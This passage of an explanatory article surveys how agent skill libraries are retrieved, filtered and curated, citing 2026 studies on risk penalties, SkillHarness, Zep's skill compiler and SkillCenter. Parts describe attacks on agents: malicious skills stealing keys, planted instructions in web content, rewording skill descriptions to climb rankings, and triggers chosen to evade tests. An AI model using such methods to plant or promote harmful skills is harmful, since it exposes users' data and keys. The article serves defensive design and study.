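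Training is a harder problem to fix. Zheng and colleagues trained their models on tasks that GPT-4o-mini had written to suit existing skills. The models learned to rank the original skill above others chosen as wrong answers. Because public collections contain many skills that do the same job, the team removed near-copies of the original from the wrong answers, including any with an embedding similarity above 0.92. This was sensible for measuring relevance, and it raised the embedding model's Hit@1 by 4 points. But it would also remove a faulty near-copy of a good skill, so the model would not be trained to rank the good one above it. If the originally sampled skill was itself faulty, training would teach the model to rank it first.

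Even a retriever that reads perfectly cannot distinguish between cases in which the request and the skill are worded identically. The migration skill suits a project with numbered migration files but not one that generates its own. If both projects need the fax column removed and word the request the same way, a retriever that reads only the request and the skill must give the same score in both. Likewise, it must give the budget skill the same score for the same request before and after the skill's rates expire.

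A retriever that also read the project's files could distinguish the two projects, but it would still miss the expired rates unless it consulted a current source. Each additional source would help it distinguish some cases that otherwise look alike, but it would then be checking facts about the environment, not just matching the task to the skill's text. Adding safety and quality signals to the ranking is a separate step, and attackers can try to manipulate the ranking itself.

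### How well relevance predicts success

How much this matters depends on how closely relevance correlates with success. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 72 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Graph of Skills chose eight skills for each task, and the researchers made three variants of each selection by removing the top-ranked skill, adding an irrelevant one, or replacing one with a similar skill. They ran the original selection and each variant once per task, for a total of 288 runs.

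The agent passed at least some tests on 23 tasks with the original selection and on 25 without its top-ranked skill. To see whether relevance predicted success, the researchers calculated the chance that a successful run scored higher than an unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The total relevance of a selection gave 0.435 and its highest single relevance score gave 0.418, so neither was a useful predictor. A model trained on the results of other runs reached 0.717.

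These figures compare runs on different tasks, so they partly reflect which tasks were hard. An agent can fail a hard task even with a very relevant skill. The retriever had also already selected these skills as the best in its library, so they may differ little in relevance. The result is therefore compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that relevant skills help on average. Relevance seems useful for excluding skills on other subjects but a poor predictor of which remaining skills will work.

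Choosing a slightly wrong skill often has mild consequences. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) compares an agent's results on 199 tasks with no skill, with the right skill, and with the most relevant wrong one. The wrong skill usually made the agent less efficient without changing whether its answer was correct, and it turned a correct answer into an incorrect one in only a minority of cases. However, these wrong skills were meant for neighboring tasks. The comparison did not cover faulty or malicious versions of the right skill, which an agent has more reason to follow.

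Agents do not reliably catch the retriever's mistakes. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that for most models tested, whether the retrieved set contained a suitable skill had little effect on whether the model loaded a skill. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 were more selective than the open models, but they also loaded skills when none of those retrieved were suitable.

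## Filtering skills at retrieval time

A retrieval-time filter removes or demotes candidate skills after the task is known and before the agent reads them. It uses information that a relevance score leaves out, such as a security scan's result or the tools a skill needs. The filter can admit a hypothetical `database-migration` skill for one task and withhold it for the next, whereas a check at installation has to accept or reject the skill for every future task.

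Some filters require a skill to meet certain conditions, however well it matches the task. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system whose search considers a skill only if it is active, the caller is allowed to read it, and its stated conditions of use fit the request. The search excludes retired versions and skills with an unresolved conflict, regardless of their relevance scores.

Other filters subtract a penalty. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSelect-Serve*, rank skills by

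adjusted score = suitability − λ × risk

Suitability is a learned estimate of how well the skill fits the task, risk is 0, 0.25, 0.55 or 1 for the four levels from none to high, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a hypothetical case with λ = 0.05, a high-risk skill with a suitability of 0.80 drops to 0.75, while a low-risk skill with a suitability of 0.78 drops to about 0.77 and now ranks higher. The system also has firm limits on missing tools, length and total risk. If a skill breaks one of them, the program skips it and looks for a substitute further down the list.

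### What each signal is evidence of

A stored scan verdict is evidence about only the version of a skill's files that was scanned. A "clean" verdict means that a particular scanner found none of the problems it was built to detect. It doesn't show whether the skill's instructions work. Many verdicts also depend on the task. While collecting test cases, *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to sort skills with unjustified side effects. The model classed 161 as obviously malicious and 1,618 as risky only in some contexts. A verdict stored before the task is known can't establish whether a skill in the second group is safe to use for that task.

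The publisher's identity indicates who is accountable for a skill and what else the account has released. Hiding every skill from hightower6eu would have removed hundreds of malicious skills from ClawHub's results at once, but only after somebody had identified the account as malicious. A known publisher can still make mistakes, such as leaving expired rates in a budget skill. The filter must also check the exact account, because the Paperclip clones came from an organization with a similar name.

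A skill's popularity is evidence that its installer has run many times, but weaker evidence that people found it useful, because few users report back. The cloned Paperclip skills were trending while they stole keys. A quality score based on tests is better evidence, but only for tasks and models like those tested.

A skill's declared conditions of use are evidence of what its author intended. The simplest condition to enforce is a list of required tools. Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested five restricted environments and found that 44% to 81% of unfiltered selections included a skill that could not run there. Filtering by tool removed all of these skills. It also lowered the hit rate, the share of tasks for which at least one selected skill was suitable, by 5.7 points on a machine without internet access and by 20.5 points in a Python sandbox with three tools. A language model had assigned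 the tool labels, so the filter is reliable only if those labels are correct.

Skill authors' warnings about when not to use a skill have shown less value. The search program in *SkillBrowser* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) counts such warnings against a skill, but removing this penalty barely changed its search results.

A model can also read the task and the skill together. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk of a skill's general capabilities from the risk of using it now. A skill that runs shell commands may be safe for listing files but dangerous just after the agent has read a hostile web page. The program described in the paper scores the risk of a proposed use from the request, the skill and the agent's recent history. It does this slightly later than a retrieval filter would act.

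The researchers tested the method on 450 cases in which outside content contained planted instructions. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of truly high-risk cases among those ranked highest, averaged over every possible cut-off. A random order would score up to about 0.36, because at most 164 of the 450 cases were high-risk by the study's definition. The best score based on the skill alone was 0.380, little better than chance. The combined score, which also uses the request, was modestly better at 0.439. Gains were smaller on familiar kinds of attack, and the researchers recommend using the method in addition to scanning.

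The field has no common way to weigh success, cost, delay, safety and risk against each other in one decision, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists as an open problem.

### Returning no skill

A filter can also reject every candidate, most simply by requiring a minimum score, such as the cosine similarity of 0.30 that Kang and colleagues used. This matters because agents often fail to decline skills by themselves. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* reports that a model is generally no more likely to load a skill for a task beyond its ability than for one it can already do.

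SkillBrowser still lets the agent decide whether to use a skill, but the agent starts work without any and gets brief instructions for searching the library if it finds that it needs help. Ye and colleagues compared this with giving the agent retrieved skills every time. They used two groups of tasks for each model: those the model solved only with the labelled skill, and those it solved with or without that skill. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

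| Model | Skill needed: agent decides | Skill needed: always given | Not needed: agent decides | Not needed: always given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1 | 67.1 | 95.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 76.2 | 77.4 | 99.1 | 95.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.3 | 77.1 | 98.2 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.2 | 72.4 | 98.8 | 93.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 26.2 | 74.5 | 97.4 | 93.7 |

All five models did better on the tasks that needed no skill, but GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini often failed to search when they should have. Gemini gained about 29 correct answers on the tasks that needed no skill, which were the larger group, and lost about 68 on the tasks that needed one. GPT-5.4-mini's gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and Qwen3-8B gained about 119 answers with no offsetting loss. How cautious an agent should be about searching therefore depends on the model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of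 letting the agent decide whether to search, because an agent that searches also writes its own query instead of using the user's request.

### Information that a filter lacks

Users wait while a filter runs. SkillRouter, by Zheng and colleagues, has a median response time of under a second because it examines only 20 candidates closely. The sandbox runs that Liu, Chen and colleagues used to find malicious skills took up to a minute each, so even running all 20 candidates in parallel could add a minute to every task. Stronger models are slower and cost more. In *SkillsVote* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked a suitable skill first for 92.0% of tasks in a library of 1,000 skills, compared with 84.0% for SkillRouter. GPT-5.5 cost about 14 cents a query, if the listed costs are in dollars. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, did well in small libraries but much worse in one with 50,000 skills.

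Limiting how much of each skill a reranker reads saves time but can hide the difference between two skills. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of skills that do the same general job but differ in a detail that matters for the query. In one pair, both skills draw a map and calculate distances, but only one returns the distances as the query requires. They tested a reranker on 411 queries based on existing benchmark tasks. With a limit of 512 tokens, the reranker received identical text for both skills in 302 queries. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced that to 57 and lowered the share of queries in which the wrong skill ranked first from 31.9% to 23.6%. The share in which the top three included the right skill but not the wrong one rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%.

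Like a retriever, a filter rarely has access to the project itself. The agent may not learn until it starts work that a table holds the only copy of some customer records. Searching for skills later, when the agent can describe what it needs, may help. On a set of tasks that required several tool calls, agents using SkillBrowser solved 43% to 61%, while agents that received skills at the start solved 17% to 39%.

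A skill may direct the agent to fetch a web page, a package or a new version of the skill's instructions. The filter can inspect the link but not what the server will send later. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that whether a skill is safe to use also depends on retrieved content and the output of earlier tools. Excluding every skill that fetches anything would remove many useful ones, including most skills for research.

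Skills that pass a filter individually can be unsafe together. Suppose a policy forbids any skill that can both read private files and send data out. One skill only reads files and another only sends reports, so both pass, but an agent with both can read private files and send them out. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) uses this example to argue that reviewers should examine the set of skills available in a session. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument. If each skill alone allows only safe sequences of actions, any unsafe sequence must use both, so testing the skills separately won't reveal it.

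A retrieval filter has an advantage here because it can check the skills on a shortlist as a group. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, while a library of 80,000 skills forms about 3.2 billion. But the shortlist omits the agent's own tools and any skills the user has already installed. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) also points out that two skills may be unrelated in one task but connected in another, for example if one skill's list of file names becomes material for the other's report. Banning every risky pair would also stop ordinary work, since coding agents regularly read source files and upload them to a repository.

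The filter runs before the task is done, so there is no result to check its choices against. Its designers must set its thresholds from labels or past runs, and both can mislead. Zheng, Wang and colleagues used language models to label which skills looked usable. When they ran a small agent on some tasks, its pass rate was 40.0% with their selection, 37.1% with the three top-ranked skills and 31.4% with no skills. However, the judge gave the agent's work a slightly higher average score when it used the top-ranked skills than when it used their selection.

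Logs of past runs can also mislead in a subtler way, because agents choose when to load a skill. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) discusses a study of 17 language models on coding and mathematics. A model could succeed more often on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the other tasks, even though retrieving the skill had lowered its success rate. The two groups contained different tasks, so comparing their success rates made retrieval look helpful when it was harmful.

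### How much risk remains

An invented example shows what even a good filter leaves behind. A library has 10,000 skills, of which 500 (5%) are bad. A filter removes 80% of the bad skills and no good ones, which leaves 100 bad skills among 9,600:

100 / 9,600 = 1.04%

Now suppose the retriever gives the agent five skills per task, and each is an independent random pick from those that remain. The chance that at least one is bad is

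1 − (1 − 0.0104)⁵ = 5.1%

Without the filter, the chance that a task receives at least one bad skill would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With the filter, about one task in twenty still receives one, or about 51,000 a year in a library whose agents do 1,000,000 tasks. Far fewer tasks would be harmed, because the agent may not load the bad skill or follow its faulty step.

Real filters also remove good skills. If this one removed 10% of them, the share of bad skills would rise slightly to 1.16% (100 / 8,650), and some tasks would lose the skill they needed.

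The assumption that picks are independent is harder to defend, because people copy and rework skills so often that libraries contain clusters of similar ones. Even after removing exact duplicates, Kang and colleagues found public skills that did the same job in different words. In the SkillSelect-Serve tests, 88.6% of tasks had more than one suitable skill. A retriever that picks five skills for a task may therefore pick five similar skills that all contain the same mistake. A filter that misses the mistake in one is likely to miss it in the rest.

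Clustering alone can't raise the 5.1% figure much. If each pick still has a 1.04% chance of being bad, the share of tasks that receive a bad skill can't exceed five times that, or 5.2%. It could fall to 1.04% if bad skills always arrived five at a time. Clustering is dangerous because it can concentrate the failures in one kind of work. If all 100 remaining bad skills concern database changes, someone who does only that work may receive one almost every day, while most users never do.

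In Ding and colleagues' tests on 411 queries, four specialized skill retrievers ranked the unsuitable skill in a pair of similar skills among the top three results 74% to 88% of the time. The researchers had put such a skill in the library for every query, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is in a real registry.

One remedy is to group skills by their text and keep only one from each group. Across all 1,235 queries in the study, this reduced how often unsuitable skills appeared in one retriever's top three from 38.8% to 15.5%, but it also reduced how often the suitable skill appeared, from 92.6% to 83.4%. Most of these queries were of an artificial kind that the retrievers already handled well.

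### Manipulated rankings and descriptions

Attackers can undermine this random-pick calculation more directly by writing skills for popular tasks, publishing many copies and adjusting the text until it ranks well. A bad skill is then much more likely to reach the agent than its 1.04% share of the library suggests.

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) of the University of Maryland measured how much changes to a skill's text could affect its ranking. They used 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories, and left the skills' code unchanged. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases. Each was ranked only against the 20 skills in its category, so a skill placed at random would have reached the top ten about half the time. The altered skills reached the top three in 56% of cases, which is stronger evidence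 because chance would give about 15%.

Including download counts in the ranking gave partial protection. The researchers imitated ClawHub's ranking by adding 0.08 × log(1 + downloads) to the relevance scores. With natural logarithms, a skill with 579 downloads, the average in their sample of the registry, gains about 0.51 and a new skill gains nothing. Altered skills with that many downloads still won 74% of comparisons. Altered skills with no downloads won 94% of comparisons against newly published skills, but only 40% an hour later, when the competitors had collected some downloads. An attacker who can inflate download counts would avoid this disadvantage.

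In a separate test, agents chose between an original skill and a version that differed only in its description. An agent with no preference would pick each half the time. The agents chose the altered version in 77.6% of trials, averaged over GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B, and all four models favored it.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ with other registries, models and ways of choosing skills. A choice between two near-identical skills is also simpler than a real search, where the agent may have ten candidates or the user may have named a preferred one. The ranking tests used short category queries such as "email" and "tax", which are easier to target than a detailed request. The study dates from May 2026, and the models it tested are no longer the strongest. It does not establish how often an attacker would succeed today, but it is good evidence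 against choosing which skills to trust by their authors' descriptions. Account histories, independent test results and scans of the full files are harder for an author to change by rewording a description.

### SkillHarness and judgment at the point of use

Another approach is to judge safety when the agent is about to act instead of during retrieval. In *SkillHarness*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) built such a system for computer-use agents, which operate websites and programs through their screens. They write that retrieval "does not judge safety" and leave that to a planner, the model that chooses the agent's next step.

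The agent learns its skills from its own practice. Each skill records what worked, what failed and which conditions must hold before use. For example, a skill that submits a form may require the user's consent first. The planner checks these conditions against the current screen. If they don't hold, it ignores the skill's stored actions and the model works out the step from scratch. The agent can therefore respond to a warning or pop-up that appeared after the skill was retrieved.

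The researchers reviewed the learned skills by hand against the safety rules of a web benchmark. One of SkillHarness's 46 skills (2.2%) broke the rules, compared with 17 of 39 (43.6%) for SkillWeaver and 12 of 16 (75.0%) for ASI, two other learning methods. The paper's headline reduction of 57.1% appears to be the gap in percentage points between SkillHarness's rate and the average of the other two rates. These figures measure how safely the systems learned skills, before any judgment of those skills at the point of use.

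Attack tests are more relevant to that judgment. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to run the agents on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks with planted instructions. When the agents chose their own practice tasks, attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases with SkillHarness, 9.5% with SkillWeaver and 16.7% with no skills. The task success rates were 79.8%, 77.4% and 57.1%, respectively. Removing the recorded conditions and lessons from SkillHarness raised the attack rate to 10.8%, which suggests that these conditions and lessons provide much of the protection. The model also matters. In another test, attacks succeeded in 31.8% of cases with the small model MAI-UI-8B.

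These are strong results for skills an agent learned itself, using a safety policy the benchmark supplied. A public registry is a harder setting because a hostile author has no reason to record when a skill is dangerous. The researchers also found that risks unlike those met in practice could still get past the checks.

### What filtering contributes

A filter can reduce exposure to risky skills with little loss in retrieval quality when the library has good substitutes. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of SkillSelect-Serve, a small risk penalty cut the total risk score of the selected skills by 53%, from an average of 1.475 per task to 0.694. The hit rate fell from 94.3% to 93.2% (one task out of 88). A stricter limit on total risk lowered the hit rate by 3.4 points. The risk scores are based on a language model's labels, not observed harm, so the benefit in practice could be larger or smaller.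 Still, the small drop in hit rate is a good reason to try a filter even when its signals are imperfect.

Filtering also keeps a rejected skill's text away from the agent. SkillHarness's planner has to read a skill's conditions before applying them, and an attacker could write those conditions to influence the model judging the skill. A filter that relies on stored verdicts or account histories avoids this risk, but one that uses a language model to read the skill does not.

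Finally, an organization can update a filter in one place. If it learns that a skill is malicious, it can block the skill for every agent that uses the shared retriever, without waiting for the registry to act. The block has to cover renamed copies too, and it doesn't affect agents that load installed copies directly.

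## Curating a skill library

A retrieval filter can keep a faulty skill away from an agent, but the fault stays in the library. Curation deals with the library itself: it means deciding, by testing and review, which skills enter, which change and which leave. For the invented `database-migration` skill, a curator has five options:

- Admit it, so that agents can find it.
- Revise it, for example by moving the backup ahead of the change.
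- Merge it with another skill that does the same job.
- Restrict it to projects with numbered migration files, or to agents with permission to change a database.
- Retire it, so that agents no longer find it but its history remains.

The curator may be a person, a program or a language model. SkillsBench found that curated skills raised pass rates by about 16 points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves did not help. That result is a reason to take curation seriously, but it does not show which kind of review finds good skills.

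### Reading a skill and trying it out

By reading a skill, a reviewer can spot a vague step, a missing file or a command that deletes data without needing a working environment. This takes little effort, but reviewers disagree. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers up to May 2026, cites an audit of 75 medical research skills in which automated grades agreed only moderately with experts' grades (0.449, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reading also misses faults that depend on the task, such as a ratio that should have been a percentage.

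In review by trial, an agent does a set of tasks with the candidate skill and again without it. The tasks should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to write or revise the skill. Otherwise the skill may simply contain their answers. The result is

net effect = (tasks passed only with the skill − tasks passed only without it) / all tasks

Suppose a trial of `database-migration` on 40 tasks gives these invented results:

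| | Passed without the skill | Failed without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the skill | 30 | 6 |
| Failed with the skill | 2 | 2 |

The net effect is (6 − 2) / 40, a gain of 10 percentage points. The two tasks that the skill broke are worth examining, because if both come from projects that generate their own migration files, the curator can restrict the skill and keep most of the benefit.

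Forty tasks are too few to show whether the skill has a real effect, however. The skill changed the result on eight of them, and if it had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. With four times as many tasks and the same proportions, that chance falls below 1%, but the trial then requires 320 runs and a verifier for every task, and few volunteers will do that much work for a skill they give away.

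Some research systems select skills this way. According to Li, SkillGen chooses candidates by their net effect, and SkillOpt accepts an edit only if results on held-out tasks improve. In a third system, CoEvoSkills, removing the component that checks candidates lowered the pass rate on SkillsBench from 71.1% to 41.1%. Li rates the evidence for admission checks among the strongest in the field but warns against averaging the studies' results, because they used different models and tasks.

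### How Zep turns past work into skills

In November 2026, Zep, which sells memory systems for AI agents, published *Learning by Doing*, a detailed account of a curated skill library. The service it describes writes skills from agents' past work and, by default, adds them to the library without human review.

The service starts from a trace, the record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the outcome. It also records how strong the evidence for the outcome is, from an agent's own report of success, which is weak, to confirmation from a registered test suite, an authorized person or another outside system, which is strong. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of support.

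Suppose an agent adds the last-login column to the customer table and the project's test suite confirms the result. The service then takes these steps:

1. A language model summarizes the attempt and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code deletes any claim that matches no event.
2. A model in the role of Reflector drafts a new skill or an edit to an old one, replacing names and other particulars with placeholders. Each step of the procedure must cite a strongly verified success. Failed attempts can support only warnings about what may go wrong.
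3. A model in the role of Curator judges whether the cited events support each claim, and compares the draft with the skills already in the library. It can then add, patch, merge, replace or reject. If new evidence contradicts an existing skill, it can record a conflict, which hides that skill from search.
4. Further checks look at the strength of the evidence and the skill's scope, and scanners look for private data and planted instructions.
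5. The service admits the skill as a numbered version that nobody can alter afterwards. Related changes enter together or not at all.

A customer can require a person to approve every skill, or only those that use certain tools. Zep made automatic admission the default because waiting for a reviewer would delay the benefit.

Zep never runs the candidate skill because that would require a sandbox and each customer's access keys, which the company considers impractical. Customers can run their own tests and make admission depend on the results. The trace shows that one agent succeeded once with one set of actions. The skill is a generalized rewrite of those actions, so unless the customer tests it, it is still untested when an agent first loads it.

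After admission, the service learns from use. Its search multiplies each skill's text-match score by a weight

w = (k × n / (n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where n is the number of separate attempts that support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a strongly verified outcome, s is how many of those succeeded, and k sets how much the original evidence counts. Take k = 4, an invented value. A skill based on one attempt starts at 0.5. After six verified uses it rises to 0.7 if five succeeded and drops to 0.3 if only one did.

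Whether a skill counts as established depends on a separate trust value, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. Five successes in six uses give 0.44, and 50 in 60 give 0.72. This is a sensible way to withhold trust from a skill with a short record. But the formula doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so the faulty database skill from the earlier calculation would still reach 0.89 if its harmless uses counted as successes.

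### What Zep's results show

Zep had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt the tasks in three benchmarks and compiled skills from its verified successes. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then did the same tasks with and without the skills. Pass rates were 4.5 to 18.8 points higher with the skills in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark.

Most of the gain came on tasks that Opus 5.5 had already solved:

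| Benchmark | Gain where the teacher model's own success was available | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (customer support at a bank) | +17.0 points on tasks it passed in all four trials | +0.6 on tasks it never passed |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office administration) | +11.0 to +18.2 on tasks it passed | +2.0 to +5.6 on tasks it failed |
| AppWorld (programming with everyday apps) | +5.9 to +22.2 on tasks whose record a skill cites | −1.4 to +2.1 on variants of those tasks, with one exception at +9.0 |

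The headline range comes from tasks that were also used to write the skills, so it measures how well a cheap model can repeat work that a stronger one has done. That is valuable to a company whose agents handle the same requests every day, but it is weak evidence of how a shared skill will perform on someone else's tasks. In an earlier experiment with 152 EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks that had played no part in writing the skills, four combinations gained 3.9 to 5.3 points and the others showed no clear effect.

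The best evidence of transfer comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Qwen3-8B, a small model, practiced six kinds of chore and was then tested on the same kinds in unfamiliar rooms. Skills compiled from its practice raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When its prompt already contained a worked example of the same kind of chore, the skills raised the rate from 74.6% to 82.8%.

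Skills also broke some tasks. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, each combination gained 73 to 94 tasks and lost 14 to 32, counting a task as gained or lost when the majority of its three runs changed. One loss on AppWorld came from curation. One variant of a task asked for songs the user had "liked and downloaded", and another asked for songs "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of these rules, so the skill was wrong for the other variant. Zep describes such merges as a continuing risk.

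Zep lists the lack of new tasks and the reliance on the teacher's successes as limits. Its three main benchmarks did not test search weights, demotion or retirement, because agents chose from a fixed list of skills in a frozen library. Zep also did not compare its library with one built without the Curator and the admission checks. The gains are evidence that the compiled skills help, but it is unknown how much the curation contributed to them.

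### What a language model's score is worth

A library can grow much faster if a language model grades each skill's text without requiring a record of successful work. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library of 216,938 skills. A program wrote 114,565 of them from research papers, GitHub projects, web pages and forum posts, and GPT-5.2 scored each from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, practical usefulness and support from the source. The other 102,373 came from GitHub and ClawHub and did not go through this check.

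The program drops skills that score below 3, about 3% of those it writes. Of the skills it published, 82.1% scored exactly 4, so two scored skills picked at random will both have a 4 about 67% of the time (0.821²), and then the score can't be used to rank them. Sha and colleagues call this the library's most pressing quality problem and report no human ratings to compare with the model's.

Even if the scores varied more, they would rate only the skill's text. GPT-5.2 did not use the skill on a task, so a 4 means that one model found the instructions clear and plausible. The team also requires exact quotations from the source to support a skill's claims. This guards against invention, but an accurate quotation from an outdated manual would still pass. Neither check covers harmful instructions, and the team acknowledges that a skill with a perfect score could still direct an agent to leak secrets.

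The library's effect on agents' work was mixed. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, attempted programming and data tasks with three skills found by keyword search, with three irrelevant skills of similar length, and with none. The models did no better with the retrieved skills than with the irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of its tasks with no skills, 83% with retrieved skills and 84% with irrelevant ones, so the extra text itself seems to have been a distraction.

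A second test asked for details that the models could not have known, such as the doses used in a particular experiment. On these 18 tasks, every model scored zero unaided. When given the one skill that contained the answer, they succeeded in 69% of attempts. When they had to find the skill by keyword search, they scored zero again, because the search covered only titles and missed the right skill. Some of the library is therefore worth having, but the experiments did not compare high-scoring skills with low-scoring ones, so there is no evidence that the score identifies the useful skills. The score is best used to discard unusable drafts.

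### Keeping a library in order

A skill is admitted once, but the library and the software around it keep changing. Duplicates are the easiest problem to measure. In SkillCenter, 24,988 skills (11.5%) are near-copies of another, almost all of them collected from GitHub. One skill for editing slide presentations appeared in 41 repositories. Duplicates make it harder to choose the right skill. In one experiment that Li describes, selection accuracy fell from 92% with 64 skills in the library to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.

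Some curation needs no language model. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes each skill by its preconditions, operation, output, known failures, and a validator that checks the output. Its program then rates every skill on how often it helps, how many equivalents it has, whether its output fits the skills that depend on it, how often it fails, and whether it lacks a validator. Fixed rules merge copies, repair failing skills, retire little-used ones that have a duplicate, add missing validators, and fix broken dependencies. For example, if a backup skill produces a compressed archive and the restore skill expects a `.sql` file, the program inserts a conversion step between them.

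Risk also passes from a skill to those that depend on it:

risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it relies on

With α = 0.5, a sound skill with a risk of 0.1 that relies on one with a risk of 0.9 is rated 0.5 and may receive an extra validator. The idea is sensible, but removing it in the experiments lowered the success rate only from 79.5% to 79.0%.

Song and colleagues ran the more useful test of maintenance, changing only the library. They tested seven kinds of agent with a library of 200 skills, before and after a maintenance pass. Success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 41.1%, went to an agent that relied heavily on retrieval, and equals about 16 more successes in 555 attempts. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. A plan counted as a success if it exactly matched a reference plan, and nobody carried the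 plans out. Song and colleagues add that their maintenance rules can miss complex conflicts and skills that do the same job but are worded differently.

Li reports a larger effect for AutoRefine, a system that keeps adding skills as it works. In a travel-planning test, switching off periodic merging and pruning made the library 4.5 times as large, cut the rate at which agents used its skills from 0.71 to 0.08, and lowered the final pass rate from 35.6% to 31.1%. Maintenance probably matters more when a system writes its own skills than when people choose a small set by hand.

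Stale instructions are harder to find. The budget skill with expired rates would look healthy on most of the measures in SkillOps. Li proposes keeping the admission test and rerunning it. The test will fail if a library function has disappeared, but it will catch expired rates only if somebody has also updated the expected answers.

Usage records can also lead a curator to retire the wrong skill. Zep's service can drop an unused skill that rests on a single attempt, whereas SkillOps drops an unused skill only if it also has a duplicate. The SkillOps rule is safer for a skill such as restoring a database after a disaster, which may go unused for years. A run of failures does not always mean that the skill is faulty, because the agent may have ignored sound instructions, in which case rewriting the skill would damage it.

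Curators need a way to undo revisions that make things worse. Zep keeps every earlier version, and restoring one creates a new version, so the history stays complete. PSN, a research system, decides automatically whether to undo a revision. According to Li, it accepts a revision provisionally and reverses it if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With only three tasks, one unlucky failure can undo a good revision, and a fault that affects only other kinds of task will go undetected. Rollback also requires a record of why each version was admitted. Ordinary version control records who changed a file and when, but not which test or past work justified the change.

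### What curation catches and misses

Curation is best at catching errors that recur on tested tasks. A skill that does not multiply by 100 would fail a trial that asks for a percentage, probably repeatedly, and once that task is in the test set, the error cannot easily return. Curation also removes redundant copies and finds skills that nobody maintains or uses, problems that no check on a single task would reveal.

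Testing offers less protection outside the tested tasks and environments. The workflow template that sent files to the wrong folder would pass every trial in projects that use GitHub's normal location.

Rare behavior escapes for a different reason. If a skill does harm in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a skill causes harm in 1% of tasks, a set of 40 tests will miss the harm 67% of the time, and a curator needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Malicious skills are harder to detect than these figures suggest, because an attacker can choose a trigger that a test is unlikely to contain, such as a date or a particular company's name.

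Finally, a verifier can share the skill's mistake. The faulty migration skill removes the fax column before making the backup, but a test that checks only whether the column is gone and a backup file exists will pass it every time. The danger is greater when one language model writes both the skill and its tests, since the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both. Zep's service confirms who reported an outcome but, according to the company, cannot prove that the report is true. Even accurate reports can mislead, as the poisoning experiments with correctly completed tasks showed.

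### Open registries and reviewed collections

An open registry lets anyone publish a skill immediately, while a reviewed collection admits only skills its curators have checked. The main argument for openness is breadth. In SkillCenter's 18 research tasks, for example, the models needed details from specific papers, and no small team would have thought to include them all. Open publication is also fast, since a skill for a new version of a programming library can appear the day that version is released, and corrections can be published just as quickly.

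Larger skill libraries take more work to review. At 15 minutes each, reading the million skills on skills.sh would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, not counting trials or reviews of updates. At the same rate, a company that uses 300 skills could read them in 75 hours.

An open registry leaves this review work to its users. The average skill on skills.sh has about 280 installations, so if every installer spent 15 minutes reading it, they would spend 70 hours on work that one reviewer could have done in 15 minutes. Most people won't read it, and many could not judge it if they did. The flaws they miss later cause failed tasks or stolen keys, which sometimes harm customers who never chose the skill.

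Reviewed collections also have drawbacks. Skill authors wait for approval, and people with unusual needs may find nothing. Li finds moderate evidence that focused libraries often outperform comprehensive ones, but focused libraries go out of date when users' tasks change. A mistaken approval can also do more damage than a bad listing in an open registry, because users have reason to be less careful with reviewed skills.

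A small reviewed collection is the better default for agents that can reach customer data or access keys, because the damage from one bad skill can easily outweigh the work of reading a few hundred. An open registry can still supply the candidates. When one team in an organization publishes a skill to another through Zep's service, the copy arrives as a candidate and must pass the receiving team's own admission rules. SkillCenter keeps its scored and unscored skills in separate bundles so users can decline the unscored ones.

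Sharing test results would spread the work further. Zep's service already stores the evaluator's name and version, the environment and the verdict for each customer test. If skills came with such records, the next organization could see what others had tried and focus its own testing on the tasks and software they had not covered.

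## Policy checks on skills before installation

A policy check tests whether a skill's contents, origin or permissions comply with set rules. A registry can run one when somebody submits a skill, and a company can run another before its employees install it. Unlike a curator's trial, a policy check needs no tasks, verifier or working environment, so it can cover a whole registry. However, each check establishes only one limited property of a skill.

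### What each check establishes

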